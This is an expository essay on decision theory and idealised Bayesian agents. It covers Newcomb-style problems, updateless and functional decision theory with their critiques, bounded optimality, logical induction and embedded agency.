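The simple formula for expected utility gives each world the same probability whichever action the agent is considering, so it requires the choice to be irrelevant to which world is actual. Evidential theorists take "irrelevant" to mean that the choice gives no evidence about which world is actual. The columns on the left meet that condition, because the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent. Causal theorists take it to mean that the choice doesn't affect which world is actual, and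 the columns on the right meet that condition. In the earlier examples, one list of worlds met both conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares write both theories with one formula that adds up each outcome's utility times the probability that the outcome would follow if the agent took the action. The theories differ only in how they calculate that probability. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude that "maximise expected utility" does not identify the best action without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently.

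The definition of a perfect Bayesian agent therefore has a gap. If the agent reasons causally, a rival that takes one box will usually leave with far more money. One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### Can the agent just reason evidentially?

An evidential agent does well in Newcomb's problem, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can exploit it. The agent owns shares in a company and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends a letter asking for $100 million if one of two things is true:

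- there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or
- there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

The agent reads all this in the letter. Given that the letter has arrived, paying means there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing means there is one and it loses $150 million, so the evidential agent pays.

Causal reasoning gives the better answer here, which is to refuse, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay gets the letter and pays whenever there is no scandal, so its average loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses only the cost of any scandal, which averages $0.6 million.

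In an older objection to evidential reasoning, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking itself is harmless, but an evidential agent avoids it because it would be a sign of the lesion. Some philosophers reply that an agent that already knows its own desires learns nothing more about the lesion from its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence doesn't work for the blackmail, because the evidential agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

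Causal reasoning also has trouble outside Newcomb's problem. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Death can predict perfectly where the man will be, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to him and that fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If he reasons causally and expects to stay, he calculates that Aleppo is safer, but once he expects to flee, Damascus looks safer. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a coin so random that even Death cannot predict it. He refuses because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, and so thinks he already has at least a 50% chance of surviving. In fact he is certain to die unless he uses the coin, which would give him a 50% chance.

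### Counterfactual mugging

Either causal or evidential reasoning avoids the loss in each of these cases, but both lose in Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging". A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her after tails. The agent knows the rules and trusts her.

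| Policy | After heads | After tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands tails, the perfect Bayesian agent conditions on this and assigns heads a probability of zero. Whether it reasons causally or evidentially, it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses. But before the toss, a rival that would pay has an expected utility $4,950 higher by the agent's own probabilities and utility function.

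The proof of optimality assumed that a policy's expected utility is a sum in which each part depends only on the response to one observation, so the agent could choose each response separately. Here the response to tails also determines what happens after heads. Changing it from "refuse" to "pay" lowers the tails part of the sum by $50 and raises the heads part by $5,000. An agent that considers only the tails part refuses, and so gives up the $5,000 to save $50.

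This case violates the assumption that the environment's behavior depends on the agent's past actions and not on its policy. Without that assumption, choosing a complete plan at the start and choosing one step at a time can give different results, even though this problem is finite and both actions have a definite value. The predictor again needs only a little skill, since paying is the better policy if she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

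This game is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, though it may seem contrived, because the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do in this problem. Ordinary promises can have the same structure. Parfit imagined a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver offers to take to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce this, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's version she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

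Once in the city, a traveller who reasons causally or evidentially keeps his money, because paying can no longer gain him anything. The driver usually foresees this and leaves him behind, so he loses $990,000 on average. A traveller who would pay loses only $10,990 on average, counting the 1% chance that the driver wrongly disbelieves him.

The perfect Bayesian agent can avoid such losses if it can commit itself early enough. Before the coin toss, it would pay up to $4,950 for a contract that forced it to pay after tails. If it first learns of the game when told that the coin has landed tails, it is too late for a contract.

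### The updateless reply

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent uses its original probabilities to choose the best complete policy, then takes the action that policy assigns to the observation it has made. In the counterfactual mugging, the best policy is to pay if asked, so the agent pays. This makes it Bayes-optimal in this problem, unlike the perfect Bayesian agent.

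Soares and Fallenstein call this "policy selection". They note that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, if that is the best policy, but an agent that conditions cannot always imitate one that selects policies. In the original box example, the light's colour depends only on the box, so the updateless agent and the Bayesian agent both open the box after green and leave it after red.

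After tails, the updateless agent gives up $100 even though it can see that it will get nothing in return. Its builder has no reason to object, because before the coin was tossed, an agent that pays was more valuable to build. It is harder to say what the agent itself gains by paying. One interpretation is that it still cares about the world in which the coin landed heads. Another is that its original probabilities are no longer beliefs but part of a fixed rule for scoring acts.

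The loss is much larger in William MacAskill's "Bomb." An agent must take one of two transparent boxes, and it sees a live bomb in the left one. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box on seeing it, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. If the agent's policy is to take the left box even when it sees a bomb, there will almost never be a bomb, so the agent will almost always save $100. Judged by the probabilities the agent had before it saw the boxes, this policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10^26, so an updateless agent that does see the bomb takes the left box and dies.

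### The functional reply

Policy selection alone doesn't solve Newcomb's problem. The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its only policies are to take one box or to take both. If it evaluates them causally after the prediction, it still takes both.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory changes the evaluation by treating the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best result. Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they will show 7336, and one couldn't show a different answer unless the other did too. The predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator, so when the agent considers taking both boxes, it supposes that the predictor has probably foreseen this. It values taking one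 box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so it takes one.

The lesion case is different because nothing in it calculates what the agent will decide. A functional agent supposes that its health would be the same whether it smoked or not, so it smokes. Likewise, it refuses to pay the researcher because its decision doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that several systems can run the same function, and that a functional agent supposes all their outputs would change together.

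How an agent evaluates its choices matters if two perfect Bayesian agents with the same program meet in a prisoner's dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. An agent that reasons causally values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so both agents defect and get 1 each. Two functional agents cooperate and get 2 each, even though neither cares about the other.

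Cooperating can do better even when the match is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in this position with its own programmers, who might predict its choices quite well from its code.

They regard updateless decision theory as combining this idea with policy selection, and they use another blackmailer to show why it needs both. This blackmailer has a virus that would cost both sides $150 million unless the agent paid him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. He predicts what the agent will do from an early copy of its program. A causal agent that selects policies still pays, because nothing it decides now can affect the old copy. But the old copy will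 reach the same decision as the agent, and an agent that takes this into account refuses to pay. The blackmailer foresees the refusal and does not release the virus.

### What would happen if the program did something else?

A deterministic program has only one output for each input. To evaluate any other output, a functional agent has to suppose something mathematically false, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

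Soares and Fallenstein show how one attempt goes wrong. An algorithm looks for the best action by searching for proofs of the form "if the program chooses this, the result is that". Suppose it evaluates a program that always chooses "low", although "medium" would yield 2 and "high" would yield 3. The algorithm can prove that the program does not choose "medium". In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so it can prove that if the program chose "medium", the result would be 3. It may then recommend "medium".

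Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, but they consider it a technical problem. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people often have a fair idea of how others predict them. Schwarz (2018) takes the problem more seriously, arguing in *On Functional Decision Theory* that even if an agent could suppose a mathematical falsehood, its resulting probabilities would break the usual rules, because it would be accepting the basic facts of arithmetic while denying something that follows from them.

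Until someone fills this gap, a person has to draw the diagram that the functional calculation for Newcomb's problem uses to show what depends on the agent's decision. Drawing it is easy when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but much harder when she uses a rough model or a different program that usually gives the same answer.

### Do functional agents really do better?

Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, also objects to the advice. Suppose someone can escape ruin by giving a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to face blackmail again. A functional agent refuses, because agents that refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz replies that this agent is already being blackmailed, so it can no longer avoid blackmail. He concedes that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

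Schwarz then questions whether functional agents do better at all. Among people who already face a blackmailer, causal agents pay and lose $1, while functional agents refuse and are ruined. Functional agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent is blackmailed. He agrees that this can be sensible to count, particularly for an engineer who wants an agent that will do well over its whole lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how its followers do across many decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them.

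In one of his examples, a man who follows functional decision theory is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, though he would still prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If followers of the theory chose not to have children, his father would probably have had none, and he wouldn't exist. He therefore has a child and is miserable. A causal agent in his place has no child and is better off, since his choice can't affect whether he was born.

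Causal theorists answer more generally that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, a reply that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to philosophers including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce. The one-boxer is richer because the predictor gave her a better pair of boxes, but she would have gained another $1,000 by taking both, whichever pair she had been given. On this view, two-boxers choose correctly from a worse set of options. A predictor could likewise favour agents who follow alphabetical decision theory, and nobody would adopt the theory for that reason.

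Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the comparison with the alphabetical agent fails because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal agent would bind itself before the prediction to take one box, since this would make the predictor more likely to fill that box. It would not bind itself to give up smoking in the lesion case, because quitting wouldn't affect its health. So an agent that follows causal decision theory wants to stop following the theory before a prediction is made. Some causal theorists accept this and say that being inconsistent over time can be rational.

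The causal theorist's answer may show that two-boxing isn't irrational, but it doesn't show that no agent has higher expected utility. That claim is about the expected utility of whole policies, calculated from the probabilities held at the start. If the start comes before the prediction, the one-boxer expects $979,000 more than the two-boxer. To keep the claim, one must either begin the comparison after the predictor has acted or exclude environments that respond to predictions of the agent. The proof does the second, which is legitimate if stated in advance. But this excludes Parfit's driver as well as the hostile judge, and the driver's case is much harder to call contrived than the judge's.

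### Is the definition of fairness principled?

Yudkowsky and Soares report that they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory systematically does worse than a rival. Schwarz thinks that the definition guarantees much of this. A fair problem is one whose outcome "depends" only on the agent's behaviour, and each theory has its own idea of dependence:

- If it means evidential dependence, evidential agents will often come out ahead of functional ones.
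- If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.
- If it includes predictions of the agent's choice, Newcomb's problem is fair and functional agents do well.

Schwarz calls the last reading "tailored to FDT", and he has a point. One can't show that a theory does best in all fair problems by using the theory's own idea of dependence to decide which problems are fair.

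This doesn't make the whole distinction arbitrary. If the agent knows its own program, the hostile judge's prize doesn't depend on the agent's action in any of these senses, so all sides can agree to exclude her case. They can also agree to keep the case of the sponsor who pays for opening boxes after a red light. They disagree about the cases in between, where someone responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. Calling these cases gerrymandered doesn't settle what they show about good decisions.

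### Gaining by changing the utility function

Schwarz points out that an agent can get many of the same benefits without a new decision theory. An agent that would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, even if it reasons causally. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own, cooperating is the best action whatever the twin does. Schwarz would therefore build a causal agent with concerns like these. It would still lose in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems hardly ever arise.

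Miller and colleagues consider an agent that makes this kind of change itself. In their example, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI system, which promises to reward her for being nice. Suppose the system gets a utility of 10 if she is nice and 0 if she is mean, and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the system would get 10 by breaking its promise and 7 by keeping it, so it would break it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the system gets 0.

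Suppose the system visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise subtracts 5. Under the new function, keeping the reward would score 5 and paying it would score 7, so the system will pay. Alice can see this, so she is nice. The system then gets 7 by its old utility function instead of 0.

Changing the utility function here scores higher by the old function, which seems to contradict the earlier argument that an agent loses by its present standard if it takes a pill that changes its utility function. Miller and colleagues answer that the agent could not get the same result by adopting the new behaviour and keeping the old function, because the visible change is part of the behaviour and Alice responds to it.

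For this to work, the agent must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. An agent that could convince others it had changed without changing would do even better. The others know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

The same device can help in bargaining. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one has visibly come to hate receiving less than $80. The other will probably accept $20. But if both insist on $80, they both get nothing. If flexible agents split the money equally with each other, insisting on $80 earns more on average than staying flexible only when fewer than 60% of the other agents also insist on it.

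A public commitment to honesty can also backfire. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if he can't tell which it is. An agent that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 20 in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed, an agent that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one known to be capable of lying loses only 20.

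The oddest example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which raises its score under the old function.

None of this refutes the perfect Bayesian agent's optimality if the agent can change its utility function. It makes the change because doing so has the highest expected utility under its current function. If it can't change, a rival with a different function may do better by the agent's own standard. Whether that counts fairly against the agent depends on why others care about its function. Alice uses it only to predict whether she will get her reward, so she is like Parfit's driver. A villain who shoots everyone with the wrong utility function, regardless of what they would do, is like the hostile judge.

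Repeated changes to its utility function can turn an agent against its original goal, even if each change is a gain by the function it holds at the time. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by each adopting a utility function that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy the only thing it originally valued. To prevent this, it could have agreed to the first change only if that change also included a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function.

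## How much of the ideal holds for a finite agent inside the world it acts on?

Unlike most of the agents compared so far, real agents need time and resources to calculate, and they are physically part of the world they act on. Faster computers would reduce only some of the resulting difficulties.

### What the ideal costs

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then receives one of two observations. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so there are about a million after 10 steps and about 1.6 × 10^60 after 100. Backward induction avoids comparing whole policies, but it still has to visit every history unless many of them leave the agent with the same probabilities. A computer that checked a billion billion histories per second would need about 4 × 10^24 times the age of the universe to plan 100 steps.

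The probability database is also too large to store. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a robot with opinions about only 50 independent propositions. Each can be true or false, so there are 2^50 possible worlds. The robot needs a probability and a utility for each world, which makes about 2.25 quadrillion numbers, and every observation may change half of them. With 300 propositions, there would be more worlds than atoms in the observable universe.

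*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that when some actions are irreversible, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even if the agent considers only a few deterministic hypotheses. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The agent can't simply learn by trial and error when mistakes may be permanent, so it has to plan its experiments in advance.

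Fast methods exist for some priors over worlds with few states and no irreversible actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that these priors are too poor to describe the real world, where some actions, such as stepping off a cliff, are irreversible, and that they usually don't favour simple hypotheses.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

A computer with enough time and memory could finish any of the finite calculations above, but no computer can run AIXI. AIXI has to weigh every program that fits its history, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever without producing their next output.

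A computer can only run more and more programs for longer and longer, revising its estimates as it goes. Suppose that after an hour, the programs that have reproduced the agent's history and then predicted a 1 have a total weight of 0.003, and those that have predicted a 0 have a total weight of 0.001. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.75. In the second hour, another program with a weight of 0.008 reproduces the history and predicts a 0, so the estimate falls to 0.003 / 0.012, or 0.25. Each total can only rise, but the estimate can move either way, and the computer can't determine when the estimate has stopped changing.

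A quantity is "limit computable" if some program produces a series of guesses that converges on it, even if nobody can tell when the guesses are close. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version that accepts any policy within a small margin of the best is.

Designers can make AIXI computable by limiting how long its hypotheses may run. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the resulting agents are typically computable in principle but too slow to run in practice. The limit also excludes any world that takes longer to simulate, probably including the real one.

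### Knowing every consequence

A perfect Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. A logical truth holds in every possible world, and the probabilities of the worlds add up to 1, so the agent must give every logical truth a probability of 1.

*Bounded Rationality* illustrates how far people are from the ideal with an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts of arithmetic that people are sure of, so the rules of probability require them to be sure of the answer too. For the same reason, if two perfect agents who cared only about winning played chess, they would either agree to a draw at once or one would resign before the first move.

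Without logical omniscience, the agent is open to sure losses. Suppose it hasn't factored 82,717 and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the number being prime. It will pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is prime. A bookmaker who has factored the number knows that the agent loses this bet in every possible world.

Conditioning also depends on logical omniscience. Bayes' rule uses P(o | w), the probability of observation o under hypothesis w. The agent can't know this probability until it has worked out what w predicts. An agent might have a hypothesis that states the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be unable to tell whether a thunderstorm counts for or against it.

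*Embedded Agency* explains why a finite agent cannot arrive at good probabilities for mathematical claims by starting with rough ones and conditioning on each theorem it proves. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior therefore gives no weight to any fully correct hypothesis. As the agent proves more theorems, its probabilities swing wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates.

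Garrabrant and several co-authors developed logical induction, which relaxes the standard. The agent sets prices for bets on mathematical statements and keeps revising them. The prices must prevent any bookmaker whose betting strategy is quick to compute from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, but they don't have to withstand every possible bookmaker.

For example, the agent might set prices for bets on a long series of digits of π, far beyond those it has had time to calculate. If it kept paying 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 when the next of these digits is 7, and only a tenth of them were 7s, a trader with the simple strategy of selling it that bet would make money forever. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless a quickly computable pattern predicts the digits better. The agent ends up with a reasonable probability for a claim it cannot yet check.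 But it can lose individual bets to someone who has calculated the digit, and the guarantee concerns only the long run. *Embedded Agency* describes logical induction as an early attempt at a theory of this kind.

### An agent that is part of its world

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts Alexei, the video-game player, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, but Emmy can't do either with her world.

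Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it. A complete model would also have to contain Emmy, including the model itself. Her hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, so many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning don't apply to her.

One guarantee about prediction still holds, by the same argument as in the merging of opinions. If Emmy gives a false hypothesis a prior weight of 1/1,000, her probability for any sequence of observations, however long, is at least a thousandth of the probability that hypothesis gives it. But this doesn't show that she will act well, since the results about AIXI's actions require the true environment to have some weight in AIXI's prior.

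Emmy also lacks a clean boundary between herself and the world. A world much larger than she is may contain a copy of her, which makes it unclear whether "her action" means what one body does or what both do. Even a sharp boundary can distort an agent's view of the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes that AIXI judges a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the agent's own inputs and outputs. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple, but equations for the colours at each point of one person's retina would be extremely complicated.

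The parts of Emmy's mind can change, so she also has to decide whether to trust her future self. A perfect Bayesian agent that is sure its later self will choose the best action already knows what that action will be, but Emmy needs to trust later decisions that she can't predict. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route in advance but lets their later self work out each turn of the wheel.

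### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can get even a trivial choice wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it already knows that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the agent would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected utility of taking the $5 by conditioning on that action.

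Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs instead of using probabilities. It knows its own program and takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 would bring more money. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent will find the proof, if it searches for long enough, and take the $5.
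2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the $10 and anything follows from a false assumption.
3. The agent can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. So S is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

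The agent makes no logical mistake. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and the proof works because the agent takes the $5. Giving the agent more time to search for proofs makes this failure certain.

Uncertainty about its own actions would let the agent avoid dividing by zero, but it might still misjudge the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects the right-hand path to turn out badly and keeps going left, for a reason unrelated to either path.

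The agent could instead take each action at random now and then, and learn what happens. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to act randomly. Even then, it learns the effects of a rare, unpredictable act, which can differ from those of a settled habit. For example, an employer who can read an applicant's program might hire a guard with a one-in-a-million chance of stealing, but would never hire one who steals whenever it pays.

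### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers the most complete attempt yet to put a Bayesian agent inside its own hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment. The new agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent updates on both. If u is a universe, h the history and a the agent's latest action, then

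P(u | h, a) = P(a | u, h) × P(u | h) / P(a | h)

Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, this agent treats its own choice as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and it evaluates each action by conditioning on taking it. Suppose it is about to play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It gives a probability of 0.45 to universes in which both players cooperate, 0.45 to those in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two cases in which only one player cooperates. Given either action, the other player has a 0.9 probability of matching it, so the agent cooperates, as a functional agent would. But a functional agent has to suppose that its program gives an output it doesn't give. Because this agent is uncertain which program it is, it needs only Bayes' rule.

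The link between the players comes from a prior that favours simple universes. Suppose each player's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two unrelated programs takes about 2,000 bits. A universe in which both players run the same program takes little more than 1,000 bits, because its description includes the program only once, so its prior weight is about 2^1000 times as large. The paper proves that every prior of this type links agents to their environments in some universes, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. The proof uses a contrived family of universes, but the paper extends the result to agents and environments that share identifiable parts of their programs.

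When several such agents meet, each needs a prior that includes the others. If one agent adds another's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, so the other agent has to add that new policy, and so on. The paper resolves this circularity by proving that a "reflective universal inductor" exists, a predictor whose hypotheses already include universes with agents that use the same predictor. An agent that uses one learns to predict its universe correctly, and groups of these agents settle into an approximate equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its beliefs about itself and the others. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, although classical game theory rules it out.

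The agent avoids the five-and-ten problem's division by zero because its prior gives every action a positive probability after every history. To ensure this, the prior only needs to include one universe that behaves completely at random. But the paper proves that dogmatic beliefs, like those described for AIXI, can still make the agent follow any given deterministic policy. Like the agent that expects to be insane if it goes right, it would treat any departure from that policy as strong evidence of something bad, in this case that it lived in a universe with little reward.

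A good deal of the idealisation also remains:

- No computer can run the agent, and its hypotheses include universes that no computer can simulate. Any practical version would probably leave out the true universe.
- All the agents have to share one predictor, whose answers are worked out in advance to be consistent. Agents with different designers would have no such arrangement.
- The theory doesn't explain how an agent can safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure.

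The agent also still exchanges a well-defined sequence of actions and observations with the rest of its universe. So although its hypotheses include the agent itself, unlike Emmy it has a boundary and isn't yet smaller than its world. Since it reasons evidentially, it may be vulnerable to the researcher who demands $100 million in the scandal letter.

### The best program for a given machine

Another way to deal with the resources the ideal requires is to change what counts as optimal. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) asks what it would mean for things to go well for an agent, what limits the agent has, and how it can do best within them. The person assessing the agent supplies the probabilities and utilities, which the agent itself need not represent.

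Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already made this idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Their theory takes a machine M and a class of environments E as given, and compares every program that M can run. A program is bounded optimal if its expected utility on that machine is at least as high as any other's:

best program = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

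V is the expected utility of running the program l on the machine M in environments from E, including any loss from acting late. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program its machine can run, while a perfect Bayesian agent has the best function from histories to actions, even if no machine can compute it. If the machine has a fixed amount of memory, a best program always exists because there are finitely many to compare.

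The best program does not have to calculate expected utilities. If a machine faces the box with the free test and each calculation lowers its utility, a program with the rule "open if green" does better than one that works out the same answer every time.

Now suppose a label on each box states the loss if the box is bad, which is equally likely to be 12 or 2. "Open if green" is best when the loss is 12, and "always open" is best when it is 2:

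| Program | Loss of 12 | Loss of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open if green | 3.36 | 4.56 | 3.96 |
| Always open | 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Calculate each time (cost 0.5) | 2.86 | 4.7 | 3.78 |
| Store one rule for each label | 3.36 | 5.2 | 4.28 |

Calculating is worse than always following "open if green", even though that rule is wrong for half the labels. Storing a rule for each label is better still, but uses more memory. With a million labels and no simple rule to cover them, the machine might not have room to store a rule for each. Calculating would then be the best option if it used few enough resources.

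*Bounded Rationality* makes a similar point about people. The principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose, but not how to choose them. Someone at a junction can turn left, turn right, or stop to work out which is better. Stopping only delays the turn, so one of the immediate turns is generally better than stopping. But people who don't know which turn is better may still have good reason to stop and think. Habits and plans often make this unnecessary. Someone who has decided to go to the shop can keep walking without reconsidering at every step, and a musician who tried to evaluate every possible next note would ruin the performance.

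Bounded optimality doesn't specify who finds the best program. Searching through all the programs can take far more computing power than running the best one, so if the agent had to do the search itself, it would again face the problem of limited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection to a related proposal, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which imagines a superintelligent designer outside the universe choosing an agent, whereas Emmy has to work out how to think from inside it.

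### Is the ideal any more useful than a lookup table?

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo argues that the ideal agent tells us little about thinking, whether in people or in advanced AI. He compares it to a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists entirely of a giant lookup table. Ngo's version contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive within a million years. Even with two possible observations per step, the table would need about 10^30 entries for the 100th step alone. The machine would act perfectly for the whole million years, but nobody would study it to learn how reasoning works. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian agent has the same defect, because it simulates every possible universe and never does anything that resembles thinking. He suspects that his argument also applies to logical induction, though he is less confident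 of that.

Ngo adds that "be more Bayesian" is poor advice. In his dialogue, a student called Alice tries to follow it literally. An ideal agent never reconsiders old evidence, because it drew every conclusion from that evidence when it arrived. It considers every sceptical hypothesis, gives its probabilities to unlimited precision and has no need to test a theory by making predictions in advance. Alice's teacher, Bob, has to tell her not to copy any of this. Bob does recommend some habits, such as thinking in degrees of belief and starting from base rates, but these are useful in their own right, and Ngo thinks people should judge each piece of advice on its merits.

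According to Ngo, Yudkowsky holds that nobody may be able to compute the best Bayesian answer, but that Bayesian probability theory can explain why any approximation succeeds or fails. An earlier version of Ngo's essay quoted a stronger claim, that an approximation works to the extent that it matches the ideal calculation and fails to the extent that it doesn't. Ngo later conceded that he hadn't properly rebutted this claim.

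The stored rule "open if green" supports Yudkowsky's view. The rule involves no probabilities, but Bayesian calculation explains why it earns 3.36 when 60% of the boxes are good and loses 1.28 when only 20% are. It also shows that the rule becomes a bad one if the share of good boxes falls far enough. A lookup table can't explain this, because it lists the best actions without the reasons for them.

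But it is the agent's decisions that have to match the ideal, and making one part of the agent more accurate can make them worse. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that 90% of the boxes are good and that a bad one loses 60. These errors cancel out, so it opens the box after green, leaves it after red and earns 3.36. If it corrects only the second error, it will open every box and earn 1.2. Yudkowsky's claim still holds, since the agent's decisions have moved further from the Bayesian answer. Ngo's complaint about the advice also still holds, because a finite agent that corrects its errors one at a time can't assume that each correction will help.

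Some readers of Ngo's essay defended the ideal by comparing it to other idealisations. One mentioned the Carnot engine, an abstract heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Its equations don't by themselves make a car go further, but a good engine designer knows them. Another pointed out that thermodynamics describes infinitely many particles and still applies to finite systems. A third replied that such limits sometimes mislead, because the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest for infinitely large problems are impractical for real ones. The first two analogies show that an infinite ideal can be useful, but to show that this one is, its defenders have to find finite agents that it helps to explain.

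### Structured models

The definition of a Bayesian agent constrains only its behaviour. Ngo's comparison assumes that the agent goes through a list of complete universes, but a method that needs much less computation can sometimes produce the same behaviour.

*Bounded Rationality* explains how to shrink the database. Suppose a robot considers whether it is warm, whether a window is open and whether there are people in the street. A full table needs seven independent probabilities. If warmth makes an open window and people in the street more likely, but the two have no further connection, five are enough. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies, with a few probabilities for each proposition. If each of the robot's 50 propositions depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 400 numbers instead of a quadrillion.

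An agent can also reuse parts of its model. A model of a street with a thousand similar houses needs only one detailed description of a house and a short note about each exception. A small memory can therefore represent a large world if the world is regular enough.

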